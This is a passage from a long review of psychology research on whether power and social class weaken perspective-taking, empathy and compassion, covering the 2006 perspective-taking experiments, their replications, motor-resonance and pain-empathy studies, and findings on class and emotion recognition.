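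The theories also differ about what happens if Daniel tells Ruth that his father has died. If her only problem was inattention, as Fiske's theory suggests, she should feel as much concern as anyone else. On Guinote's theory, if Ruth cares only about output, she may be sorry for a moment and then go back to her orders, much as Adam Smith's European went back to his business after the earthquake in China. On Magee and Smith's theory, she would respond less than a workmate would, even though she knew what had happened. An experiment in which people hear directly about someone's suffering can therefore show whether power makes them care less or only notice less.

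## Perspective-taking: the 2006 experiments and the attempts to repeat them

If power makes people inattentive, as several of these theories predict, people who feel powerful should be worse at working out what others see, know and feel. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues tested this in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), a paper with four experiments and a small questionnaire study. The participants had nobody to comfort or help, so the paper is about what powerful people notice rather than how much they care.

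### Drawing an E on the forehead

In Experiment 1, 57 students did the power recall task in either a high-power or a low-power group, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own side, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or reverse it so that others could read it. In the high-power group, 8 of 24 students drew the E facing themselves, compared with 4 of 33 in the low-power group.

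The task measures whether people think of a viewer without being prompted, not whether they can do so when they try. But people may reverse the letter for reasons other than consideration for the viewer. For example, a student who has just written about a bullying boss may feel self-conscious and want to avoid looking foolish.

The odds of a self-facing E were 8 to 16 (0.5) in the high-power group and 4 to 29 (0.14) in the low-power group, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.6. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.29, and its standard error is the square root of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/29, or about 0.69. Going 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back from logarithms gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.94 to 13.9.

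The low end of that range would mean that power makes a self-facing E very slightly less likely, and the high end that it multiplies the odds by fourteen. The data are consistent with both because so few people drew the letter facing themselves. More than half of the sum under the square root comes from the four students in the low-power group who drew it that way. If one more high-power student had drawn a self-facing E, the interval would have run from 1.15 to 16.5 and excluded 1. With one fewer, it would have run from 0.76 to 11.7.

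Galinsky and colleagues concluded from an analysis that adjusted for other variables that high power made people more likely to draw a self-facing E. Adjustment is legitimate, and it can make an estimate more precise if the extra variables help to predict how people draw the letter. But the experiment produced only 12 self-facing Es, which is very few for a statistical model. The raw comparison narrowly misses significance, so the conclusion depends on which variables the researchers adjusted for, and psychologists in 2006 seldom preregistered such choices.

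### An e-mail, some faces and a questionnaire

In Experiment 2a, 42 students did the same writing task and two unrelated tasks, then read a story in which they and a colleague have a poor meal at a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The colleague then e-mails the friend, "About the restaurant, it was marvelous, just marvelous." The reader knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend, who wasn't at the dinner, has no way of knowing.

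The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. The high-power group averaged 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84. The high-power students seemed to forget that the friend did not know what they knew. Cohen's d was 0.77, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.41. If you picked one student at random from each group, the low-power student would give the higher rating about 71 percent of the time. Experiment 2b tested the same idea with 51 people, and d was 0.68.

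Experiment 3 measured empathic accuracy by asking seventy people to judge which emotions others were expressing. The high-power group made 4.54 errors on average, compared with 3.11 in a neutral group. Of the four experiments, this one is the most relevant to concern for others, because someone who mistakes fear for anger is unlikely to offer reassurance. It had a neutral group but no low-power group, while the other three compared only high power with low power.

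Finally, 32 people filled in questionnaires, and those who scored higher on power tended to report less perspective-taking. With a sample of 32, only fairly strong correlations, stronger than about 0.35, reach significance. The survey also can't show which caused which. People who seldom consider other viewpoints may notice disagreement less often, and so feel more powerful.

### Many Labs 3

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the e-mail task from Experiment 2a with 2,969 people, about 70 times as many as in the original. They mainly wanted to find out whether psychology experiments turn out differently at the beginning and end of a university semester. They tested ten published effects on students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada, none of which had hosted the original experiments. They also tested most of the ten on paid participants online.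 They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and they thank Galinsky and his co-author Ena Inesi for their suggestions.

The high-power group gave the message an average sincerity rating of 3.75 and the low-power group 3.80, a difference of d = 0.03 with a confidence interval from -0.04 to 0.10. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person from the low-power group would give a higher rating than one from the high-power group about 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. At the top of the interval, the figure would be 53 percent. When Ebersole and colleagues analyzed each sample separately, about one in twenty showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, and none showed one in the opposite direction.

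Both groups in the replication answered almost exactly as the high-power group had in 2006. Only the original low-power group differed, with an average of 4.84. Comparisons between different samples are rough, and the 42 students may have been unusual. But these results don't suggest that the original high-power group was unusually bad at seeing the friend's point of view.

The original experiment's small size also helps explain how it could have found such a large effect. With 21 people in each group, a difference would need a d of about 0.62 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.1, any experiment of that size that found a significant effect in the right direction would have overestimated it at least sixfold. With publication bias, most of the published results would then be overestimates.

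A defender of the original could object that participants in *Many Labs 3* did the e-mail task as one of many in a half-hour session, so any feeling of power it produced may have been lost among the other tasks. The participants were at least paying attention. They rated their own attention at 4.06 out of 5 on average and showed a strong Stroop effect, meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word when the word spelled a different colour. But the Stroop effect is very robust and doesn't depend on a fragile state of mind. Several other subtle effects also failed to appear, such as people considering an issue more important when holding a heavier clipboard. Those effects may never have been real, or a session like this may be a poor way to produce them.

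The null result counts most strongly against the idea that remembering a feeling of power affects unrelated judgements. It is much weaker evidence about how managers treat their staff, because the participants had no power over the friend in the story, who was not a rival or anyone they would ever meet. On Fiske's theory, they had no more reason than anyone else to overlook the friend. Ruth, the warehouse manager, could be good at guessing how a stranger would read an e-mail and still miss Daniel's shaking hands. The original experiment has the same limitation, so even a successful replication would have been weak evidence about Ruth.

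### Repeating the forehead task

At a conference, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) presented *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, which reports three attempts to repeat the E result. They ran the original procedure in person and adapted it for two online samples, one American and one British. Only the online American sample had a result in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

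Their abstract doesn't specify how they coded the odds ratio. If a ratio above 1 means that the high-power group drew more self-facing Es, as in the calculation above, then 0.85 is a slight difference in the opposite direction from the original claim. If they coded it the other way, 0.85 is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.18 in favour of the original claim, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.82. The first reading seems more likely, because two of the three samples did not lean in the predicted direction. On either reading, the interval includes 1 and excludes the original estimate of 3.6.

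The original interval was so wide that it doesn't contradict the new one. Combining the two estimates, with about nine times as much weight on the new one because it is more precise, gives an odds ratio of 0.98 on the first reading (interval 0.64 to 1.49) and 1.31 on the second (0.86 to 2.00). The new data make a large effect improbable, but a modest one remains possible. If 12 percent of people without power draw a self-facing E and power raises that to 20 percent, a researcher would need about 325 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

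Of the five studies in the 2006 paper, only Experiment 2a is known to have had a large direct replication. Experiment 1 has had a direct replication in person, but only in a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample sizes. Experiment 2b, Experiment 3 (on emotion recognition) and the questionnaire study do not appear to have had any direct replication. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only *Many Labs 3* and records it as a failure. That result concerns only Experiment 2a, though a reader could easily take it as a verdict on all five studies. Experiment 2b is so similar to 2a that the failure is a good reason to doubt it too. Experiment 3 used a different outcome and comparison group, so its result is still largely untested.

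### Does writing about power make people feel powerful?

When an experiment with the recall task finds no effect, either power doesn't affect the outcome or the writing didn't make anyone feel powerful. Some researchers have therefore studied the task itself.

In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova, Calin-Jageman and colleagues (2015) tried to repeat a finding that people who remember having power become much better at golf and darts, with effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.73. In their first experiment, 73 students wrote for three minutes, either about having power or about dealing with someone the day before, and then attempted eight putts. The power group made an average of 4.25 and the control group 4.05. When a second group of students putted from twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71. Neither difference was significant. Across these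 and two online experiments in which people traced drawings in a mirror image, with 603 participants in total, the effect size for motor skill was 0.09, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.22.

Power might change how people think about others without improving their putting, so this null result alone is weak evidence about perspective-taking. The students' reactions to the writing task are more relevant. In the first golf experiment, independent raters scored the amount of power in the essays at 5.43 out of 8 for the power group and 1.25 for the control group, so the students had clearly followed the instructions. But the students' own ratings of how much they had felt in charge of the situation they described averaged 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5. Apparently people feel fairly in charge of an ordinary conversation. The gap was larger in the second golf experiment, but across the project the changes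 in performance were unrelated to the differences in power that the students or the raters reported.

Even that question was about the past, and a man may remember feeling powerful as captain of a school team without feeling any more powerful now. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested whether the methods changed people's sense of power in three preregistered studies of concern for reputation. The recall task failed to change it in the first study, and a method based on words failed in the second. For the third, they modified the high-power version of the recall task to suit online participants. This version did change people's sense of power, but it had no detectable effect on their concern for reputation.

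The first and third of these studies both found no effect on the outcome. Participants in the first didn't feel noticeably more powerful, so the study couldn't show what feeling powerful does. In the third they did, so the null result is evidence about power itself. It's unclear which study the e-mail result in *Many Labs 3* resembles. Ebersole and colleagues found that the effect was no larger among people who wrote longer essays, but a long essay doesn't necessarily mean a strong feeling of power.

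Heller and Ullrich raised a similar doubt in *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017). Theories disagree about whether feeling powerful should strengthen or weaken self-control, and Heller and Ullrich warn in their subtitle that "episodic priming", another name for the recall task, "may not provide the answer".

### The defence that recall has to be easy

In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures. They argue that people pay attention to how easily a memory comes to mind as well as to what it contains. Someone who immediately recalls a time when they were in charge may conclude that they often are, but someone who has to search for several minutes may conclude that they rarely are, and the exercise could even leave them feeling weaker.

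They tested this in four online experiments. In the first three, with 97, 146 and 100 people, participants did the recall task, answered questions on one outcome, and then rated how easy it had been to remember. The outcomes were how confident they felt, how long they would take to leave a flat if their landlord wanted them out, and how acceptable they found speeding when late for an appointment. Among people who found the recall especially easy, those in the high-power group felt more confident, said they would take longer to move out, and were more tolerant of speeding. Among people who found it relatively hard, these differences disappeared or leaned the other way.

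The researchers measured ease by asking participants and didn't control it, so the people who found recall easy may have differed in other ways, such as by holding powerful jobs. Participants also rated ease after answering the outcome questions, which could have influenced their ratings. The fourth experiment avoids both problems. Lammers and colleagues asked 202 people for either two or eight examples of having or lacking power. After two examples, the high-power group rated their confidence at 5.26 out of 7 and the low-power group at 4.09. After eight, the ratings were 4.76 and 4.62, and the difference was no longer significant. This is good evidence that ease matters for confidence. About half of the change came from the low-power group, who were more confident after struggling to recall eight occasions when they were powerless than after recalling two.

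Another criticism of the recall task is that participants guess what the researcher wants and oblige. In the same experiment, asking for eight examples had less effect than asking for two, even though it should have made the purpose more obvious.

The argument is less convincing, however, as an explanation for *Many Labs 3*. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking. In the first three, participants found the task fairly easy, with average ratings between 5.0 and 5.8 out of 7. At the average level of ease, the task had a significant effect on confidence but not on defying the landlord or on speeding. So even if the students in *Many Labs 3* found the recall about as easy, we would have no firm reason to expect it to affect how they read an e-mail. Ease could explain an overall effect near zero only if many of the students had struggled with the recall.

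Lammers and colleagues suggest that students might struggle to remember having power during their final exams, when their professors' power over them is on their minds. If so, the effect of recalling power should change over the semester. *Many Labs 3* was designed to compare students at different points in the semester, and it found little evidence that the timing changed any of the experimental effects. This is an indirect test, since nobody measured how easily the students remembered having power.

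A similar dispute followed an attempt to repeat experiments that compared power over others with power over one's own life. In their reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers argue that the new results largely support their own. They blame an unreliable measure for the weaker effect on stereotyping, and a change in the instructions for the absence of an effect on approach behaviour. Either explanation may be correct, but if a change in the instructions can remove the effect, a brief memory of power is less likely to be an adequate substitute for twenty years of running a company.

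*How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (2013) also points out that researchers do not control how participants remember an event. Some may dwell on its circumstances, which would exercise the same kind of reasoning that a later perspective-taking task requires. Someone who writes about a difficult boss may well wonder what the boss wanted and why he was angry. She would then start the e-mail task with some practice at thinking about another person's mind, whereas someone who writes about captaining a team may have had none.

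### Which group changed?

Even when the recall task works, researchers can misread the results if they have no neutral group. Suppose people normally score 10 on a test of perspective-taking, a high-power group scores 10 and a low-power group scores 12. A researcher who compared only those two groups might report that power reduces perspective-taking, when powerlessness had increased it.

Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, found that most research on power lacks a neutral group. They collected 399 studies available by February 2015. Of these, 257 (64 percent) compared only high power with low power, and 68 (17 percent) had high-power, low-power and neutral groups. Of the remaining 74, 71 compared high power with a neutral group and 3 compared low power with a neutral group. More than half of the studies without a neutral group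 nevertheless attributed their results to high power, and only 6 percent attributed them to low power.

Experiments 1, 2a and 2b of the 2006 paper all have this design. Their results fit equally well with Fiske's idea that people watch those they depend on and with the idea that power makes people self-centred. The difference matters for the older argument about safety and pity. If being at someone's mercy makes people more attentive than usual, those who escape that position may only return to an ordinary level of attention, but if power reduces attention below that level, their attention could fall further.

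Schaerer and colleagues also argue that high and low power can change people in the same direction. In an unequal relationship, both sides may think more about what they can get from each other than two equals would. In two experiments they ran, people with low power took less action than people with high power, but both groups objectified others (treated them as tools for their own purposes) to the same extent.

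*Many Labs 3* could not have detected a shared change of this kind because it had no neutral group. Its two groups gave nearly identical answers, which rules out all but a tiny difference between them, but both could have been better or worse than usual at seeing the friend's point of view. The emotion-recognition experiment had no low-power group. Its high-power group made more errors than a neutral group, but people who remembered being powerless might have made just as many. In that case, the cause would be remembering an unequal relationship rather than having power. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues concluded in an earlier paper, *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* (2016), that comparing high power only with a neutral group exaggerates the effect of high power.

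A repeat of Experiment 3 that added a low-power group and measured how powerful people felt at that moment would separate these possibilities. Each group would need about 390 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) between any two groups. The original experiment had 70 people in total.

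## Responses to others' distress and movements: experiments from 2008 onward

The forehead and e-mail tasks did not involve anyone in distress. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues sat pairs of strangers two feet apart and had them tell each other about something that had hurt them badly. Each listener heard about the suffering directly, so the study can help distinguish failing to notice distress from failing to respond to it.

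### Strangers telling each other bad news

The researchers randomly sorted 118 students, 70 women and 48 men, into same-sex pairs of strangers. Before talking, the students rated their mood and filled in a questionnaire on their sense of power, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want". Each then thought of an event from the past five years that had caused them great pain. A coin flip decided who would describe theirs first, and after about five minutes they swapped roles. About 30 percent of the stories were about death or grave illness, such as a friend's terminal diagnosis, and 20 percent were about trouble in a close relationship, such as a break-up.

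After each turn, the talker rated how disturbed, distressed and troubled they had felt. The listener rated their own distress on the same items, and rated their compassion by how touched, compassionate and sympathetic they had felt. The listener also estimated the talker's distress, and electrodes recorded their heartbeat.

In the main results, each extra standard deviation of distress in the talker went with 0.36 of a standard deviation more distress in listeners with a low sense of power, and with practically no change (-0.02) in listeners with a high sense of power. For compassion, the figures were 0.31 and -0.19, and the -0.19 did not differ reliably from zero.

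Both contrasts were significant, though the one for distress was barely so. For each standard deviation increase in listeners' sense of power, the link between the talker's distress and the listener's was weaker by 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.004 to 0.40. "Low" power means low relative to the other students. The average score for sense of power was 5.19 out of 7, and a student one standard deviation below average scored 4.26, which is still above the midpoint.

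The heart recordings measured respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the slight quickening and slowing of the heart with each breath, which tends to increase when people calm themselves. It rose with the talker's distress in listeners who felt powerful and showed no reliable change in the others. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that the powerful listeners were shielding themselves from the talker's distress, though they call this interpretation speculative.

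Coders who did not know the participants' scores rated the stories told to powerful listeners as somewhat more intense than those told to less powerful ones.

### Mood, misreading or lack of interest

Before the conversation, students who felt powerful were already happier and less distressed, and they reported less compassion. The effects on distress and compassion did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for these starting differences, so the students' better mood is unlikely to explain them.

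Another possible explanation is that powerful listeners misread their partners. The correlation between the talker's distress and the listener's estimate of it was 0.24 for listeners with a low sense of power and 0.22 for those with a high one, so both groups estimated poorly, even from two feet away. Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that misreading did not explain their results, but a second test gives some reason for doubt. It found that a higher sense of power weakened the link between the talker's distress and the listener's estimate by 0.14. This effect was not significant (p = 0.15), but it was in the direction expected if powerful listeners misread their partners, and it was 70 percent as large as the effect on the listeners' own distress. A sample of 118 is too small to show whether such a difference is real.

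Van Kleef and colleagues favour a third explanation, that powerful people have less desire to connect with others. Students who felt powerful were less keen to get to know their partners, and talkers felt less connected to powerful listeners. When the researchers adjusted for the wish to be friends, the link between the talker's distress and that of low-power listeners fell from 0.36 to -0.07. Kipnis had found something similar in 1972, when managers with formal powers were less likely to want a coffee with the worker.

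That adjustment is less convincing than it looks. The students answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so being moved by a story may have made a listener want to be friends. The adjusted figure is also very imprecise. A p-value of 0.87 for a slope of -0.07 implies a standard error of about 0.43 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly -0.9 to 0.8, well within which lies the original 0.36.

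### Feeling powerful without being given power

Van Kleef and colleagues measured the students' sense of power rather than assigning it, so the study can't show that power caused the weaker reactions. The researchers acknowledge that a student with plenty of friends may feel influential and also have little interest in one more acquaintance, and that cheerful people may avoid conversations that might spoil their mood. They also point out that scores on the questionnaire correlate with people's actual standing and predict the same behaviour as assigned power does. This suggests that the questionnaire measures something related to power, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The researchers ask for experiments that assign power at random.

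The study does support a prediction that students who feel more powerful in their relationships will tend to react less to a stranger's distress. The pairing was random, so they can't have picked less troubled partners. But nobody in the room had power over anybody else, so the result is little evidence of what would happen to Ruth, the warehouse manager, if the company promoted her.

The result also fits poorly with Rousseau's maxim about exemption, because a student who usually gets his way can lose a friend to cancer as easily as one who doesn't. If exemption explained the result, a sense of power should matter less for stories about death than for stories about being bullied or ignored. Comparing the topics would test this, but only about 35 of the stories were about death or illness, and very few were about bullying.

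### A magnetic pulse and a rubber ball

Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi randomly assigned people to feel powerful or powerless, but they measured the response of the brain's motor system, which is further from compassion. Their paper, *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2014. Obhi told the editor Howard Kaplan in 2019 that it grew out of research on mimicry, which is unintentionally copying another person's gestures. Psychologists had found that people who feel powerless mimic powerful people more than the reverse, and Obhi's group wanted to know whether the motor system showed the same imbalance.

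The researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a brief current through a coil held against the scalp. The resulting magnetic pulse activates the part of the motor cortex that controls the opposite hand, and the hand muscles twitch a moment later. According to *Reflecting on Mirror Mechanisms*, the size of the electrical response in the muscle indicates how excitable the pathway from cortex to muscle was when the pulse arrived. If identical pulses produce a bigger response while someone watches a moving hand than while they watch a still one, watching the movement has made the motor system readier to act. This increase is called motor resonance. It can be hard to detect, and *Reflecting on Mirror Mechanisms* found it only with weak pulses.

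According to *Laurier-led study helps explain why the boss ignores you* (2013), a press release from Wilfrid Laurier University, Obhi's employer at the time, 45 people took part. They did the power recall task in high-power, low-power and neutral groups, then watched videos of a right hand squeezing a rubber ball between thumb and index finger three to seven times while the researchers delivered the pulses.

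The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group. The neutral group fell in between, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* reports that it did not differ significantly from either. So the experiment does not establish whether feeling powerful reduced resonance, feeling powerless increased it, or both. Obhi put the finding more strongly when he told Kaplan that the powerful people "weren't really mirroring".

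If the groups were equal, each had 15 people. With groups of that size, a difference between two of them must be about d = 0.75 to reach significance. If the true difference were medium (d = 0.5), such an experiment would detect it only about one time in four, and would then overestimate it. The lack of a significant difference from the neutral group is therefore weak evidence that there is none. *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014), in the student newspaper The Varsity, reported that scientists wanted the study repeated with more participants.

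No such repeat appears to have been published. Later researchers have tested related ideas, mostly with a different method.

### Copying a stranger's finger

Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, used a reaction-time task. Participants see a "1" or a "2" on a screen and respond with their index or middle finger. At the same moment, a hand on the screen moves one of its fingers. People are slower when the hand moves a different finger from the one they need to use, and the size of the delay measures how strongly they tend to imitate the hand.

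Farmer and colleagues ran five experiments, varying the status of the person on the screen in three and power in the other two. The most relevant used the power recall task with 146 students in California, more than three times as many people as in the rubber-ball study. Seeing the wrong finger move slowed them by about 52 milliseconds, but the delay did not differ reliably between the high-power, low-power and neutral groups. Across the five experiments, the data were about four to seven times as likely if status and power had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. However, that alternative allowed for very large effects, so a small effect could still exist.

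The students who had written about having power did react more slowly overall, whichever finger moved. Farmer and colleagues suggest that these students were paying less attention or trying less hard. The same could have happened in the rubber-ball study. Someone who feels powerful and is bored by a video of a hand may show little motor resonance without any change in how they respond to people in particular. Videos of a moving object, with no person in them, would help show whether attention was the cause.

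Farwaha and Obhi (2021), in *The effects of socioeconomic status and situational power on self-other processing*, used the same kind of task with people from the local community instead of students, and got a different result. People led to feel powerless showed more interference from the other person's movements than those led to feel powerful, and people of low socioeconomic status showed more than people of high status. The effect of feeling powerful did not depend on socioeconomic status. The study again compared only high and low power.

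It is unclear why the two teams disagree. They studied different populations, and either result could be a fluke. Running the same task with both students and people from the community would be more informative than another variation on the method.

Obhi's laboratory has also returned to magnetic stimulation. Farwaha and Obhi (2019), in *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, compared "leaders", who have more followers than accounts they follow, with "followers", who have fewer. The followers showed more motor facilitation while watching someone act. This is the closest follow-up in technique, but the study did not assign participants to the groups, and a large following brings attention or status without necessarily giving control over anything. *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, a dissertation that brings this work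 together, reports that the leaders also mimicked a partner less during an online interaction.

Even a clear result from a finger task wouldn't settle what happens in the motor cortex. Hétu, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral and TMS Markers of Action Observation Might Reflect Distinct Neuronal Processes*, raise the possibility that behavioral tasks and TMS measure different things. So neither the null result from Farmer and colleagues nor the later positive result shows whether the rubber-ball study replicates.

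### From a squeezed hand to empathy

Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi concluded that reduced motor resonance might be one mechanism by which power changes how people process those they interact with. The Laurier press release was bolder, with a headline that promised to help explain "why the boss ignores you". In it, Obhi suggested that the effect might account for chief executives who ignore their employees, and imagined that it could be stronger in leaders who are reminded of their power every day. KMUW's public-radio report *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013) presented the finding as evidence that power "fundamentally changes how the brain operates".

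The Association for Psychological Science went further, saying that feeling powerful can impede the brain's "empathic functioning". It also quoted Dacher Keltner, who had no part in the experiment, as saying that "power diminishes all varieties of empathy". Keltner had co-authored Van Kleef's study, which found no significant difference between more and less powerful listeners in how accurately they judged distress.

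By 2017 the claim had become "Power Causes Brain Damage", the title of an article by Jerry Useem in *The Atlantic*. In *Power Doesn't Cause Brain Damage* (2018), Neuroskeptic, a blogger for *Discover* magazine, objected that the experiments in the article found no damage, only changes lasting an hour or so at most. The effects might become permanent in people who hold power for years, but they might equally wear off as people get used to feeling powerful. Neuroskeptic also argued that powerful men abuse others largely because they can get away with it, which requires no loss of empathy. Hume had similarly argued that the strong have only their own kindness to restrain them.

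Inferring compassion from responses to a squeezed ball requires three assumptions: that motor resonance leads people to copy others, that copying helps them share others' feelings, and that sharing feelings makes them care. The first has some support. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Motor Resonance and Nonconscious Mimicry* (2010), Hogeveen reported a moderate correlation between resonance and mimicry, and concluded that resonance alone may not be enough to produce mimicry. The other two assumptions are weaker, as Zaki and Ochsner's evidence about autistic people suggests. For example, a card sharp watching a dealer's fingers may show strong motor resonance but feel nothing for the dealer.

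The best evidence for a link between motor resonance and empathy comes from movements that involve another person. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* reports an experiment in which 35 people watched several kinds of hand movement while researchers stimulated their motor cortex. Resonance appeared only when the hand reached out to grasp another person, not an object, and it was stronger in observers who scored higher on emotional empathy. This suggests that resonance is more social than simple muscle rehearsal, but it also makes a hand squeezing a rubber ball an odd choice for measuring empathy. Comparing powerful and powerless observers as they watch one person take another's hand would be more informative.

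### Watching someone in pain

Other researchers have measured responses to seeing someone in pain. The anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula are active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else get hurt. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* describes this overlap but notes that each region's contribution remains unclear. Activity in these regions is closer to shared feeling than motor resonance is, but it doesn't show that the observer wants to help.

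In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) recorded electrical activity at the scalps of 38 Chinese students. The students did the power recall task, then looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. If power dulls the response to others' pain, this activity should differ less between painful and harmless pictures in the high-power group.

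The high-power group's brain response to others' pain was not detectably smaller than the low-power group's in any of the four components examined. Two of these components did distinguish painful pictures from harmless ones, so the pictures had the intended effect. The writing task did too, since the high-power group rated their current sense of power at 4.74 out of 7 and the low-power group at 4.03. On a nine-point scale of pain, the high-power group rated the painful pictures 4.51 points above the harmless ones, and the low-power group 4.43 points.

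Ma and colleagues nevertheless concluded that power tends to enhance early sensory processing of every picture, painful or not. This conclusion depends on one component, for which the groups differed at p = 0.06. They report that they had planned to analyse average amplitudes but switched to peak amplitudes for that component after seeing the data. The null result for pain is also uncertain, because with 19 people in each group only a difference of about d = 0.66 or more would have been significant. They describe the study as underpowered, and it had no neutral group.

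Luo and Schnall (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in a conference poster, *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*. Across five studies, they found that powerful participants were less empathetic towards people in pain, to a degree that depended on the participants' traits. Five studies are more persuasive than one, but the abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so readers cannot properly weigh them against the null result.

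Luo and Schnall started from the finding that power also lessens people's own pain. If we understand another person's pain partly through our own pain system, anything that numbs us might make us respond less to others. This idea is closer to the older argument about vulnerability than most research on power is, although it concerns present pain, while Aristotle and Rousseau wrote about the suffering people expect later. Researchers could test it by giving participants power, measuring how much a harmless heat pulse hurts them, and checking whether those it hurts least are also the least moved when someone else receives the pulse.

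## Wealth and social class: findings from 2010 and their replications

Psychologists can make a student feel powerful for ten minutes, but they can't make her rich, so researchers who study wealth have mostly compared people who already differ in income, education or self-rated rank. These comparisons are poor at showing causes. But they test the claim that safety weakens pity more directly than experiments on power do, because money protects people from harm and directing a Lego project does not. A rich woman who falls ill can pay a specialist and won't lose her home while she recovers.

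A press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Upper-Class People Have Trouble Recognizing Others' Emotions*, uses childcare to explain why poorer people might attend more to others. Parents who can't afford a nursery need to stay on good terms with the neighbours or relatives they ask to watch their children. Like Fiske's secretary, they have reason to watch the people they depend on. Piff and colleagues (2010), in *Having Less, Giving More*, added that lower-class people have fewer resources, face more threats and feel less in control of their lives. Piff's team predicted that they would adapt by looking after each other rather than putting themselves first.

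Dependence and threat lead to different kinds of attention. A mother who relies on her neighbour has reason to learn the neighbour's moods. A man who lives on a dangerous street has reason to watch strangers' faces, but he needn't wish the strangers well. Neither case depends on Rousseau's maxim about exemption.

There is also a reasonable argument for the opposite prediction. Lee, Khaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *Higher self-assessed subjective social status is associated with worse perception of others' emotions* that people who read others well may do better at school and at work, and so rise in status. If both processes operate, their effects could cancel out.

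### Reading other people's emotions

*Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, Côté and Keltner, 2010) reported three studies in which lower-class people judged emotions more accurately than upper-class people. According to the website Big Think, 200 university employees named the emotions in photographed faces, and those with only a high school education scored 7 percent higher than those with more education. In another study, students did a mock job interview in pairs, then reported their own feelings and guessed their partner's. Those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder guessed more accurately.

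The remaining study was an experiment. Eighty-one students thought about someone at the very top or bottom of society, which was meant to make them feel lower or higher by comparison. They then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, choosing which of four words described the emotion in photographs of eyes. Those who had thought about someone at the top did better. According to the press release, this meant that feeling lower improves people's reading of emotions, but there was no neutral group, so feeling higher could equally have made it worse. With about 40 students in each group, a difference had to be roughly d = 0.44 or more to reach significance.

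Kraus and colleagues attributed the class difference to how people explain events. Lower-class people more often point to circumstances, such as a factory closing, and this habit statistically accounted for their greater accuracy in reading emotions. It could also increase pity by making misfortune seem less deserved.

Deveney, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How generalizable is the inverse relationship between social class and emotion perception?*, repeated the ladder experiment online and found that the comparison didn't change where people placed themselves. Those who had thought about the top should have felt lower, but they placed themselves on average at rung 4.83, against 4.66 for the others. The two groups did equally well on the eyes test, as one would expect if neither felt any different.

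The participants' own rankings did support the 2010 result. Across all 179 people, each higher rung was associated with a score about half a point lower on the 36-item test. The standardised coefficient was -0.15, meaning that scores were 0.15 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in self-ranked class. This link was no longer significant when Deveney and colleagues excluded people with high scores on an autism questionnaire, but the exclusion also made the sample about a quarter smaller.

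They then analysed three much larger samples from TestMyBrain, a website where people take psychological tests and see their scores. These participants had reported their education and, in two of the samples, their family's income when they were children, but had not ranked themselves on a social ladder. On the eyes test, people whose parents both had degrees scored about one point higher than people with no graduate parent. The participants' own education made no reliable difference among 2,726 people. Graduates did slightly better than non-graduates on an easier test of happy, sad, angry and fearful faces, taken by 2,564 people, and on a test of whether two faces showed the same emotion, taken by 2,079. The associations in these samples were tiny, with standardised coefficients from 0.02 to 0.09, but none ran in the direction Kraus and colleagues had found.

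Two other American online samples, of 300 and 451 people, gave results much closer to those of 2010. The larger study was a preregistered replication of the smaller. Participants identified themselves as poor, working class, middle class, upper middle class or upper class, and took the eyes test. The correlations between class and score were -0.17 and -0.25. On average, each step up in class went with 1.17 fewer correct answers.

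Defenders of the 2010 finding have argued that visitors to a website like TestMyBrain are unusually curious about psychology, and that its tests of basic emotions were too simple to reveal a difference in expertise. They have also objected that its version of the eyes test left out the definitions of the emotion words, which may have favoured educated people. This last objection is reasonable, but Deveney and colleagues had adjusted for scores on a vocabulary test. Imperfect adjustment could have hidden a small disadvantage among educated people, but is less likely to have hidden one as large as the correlation of -0.25.

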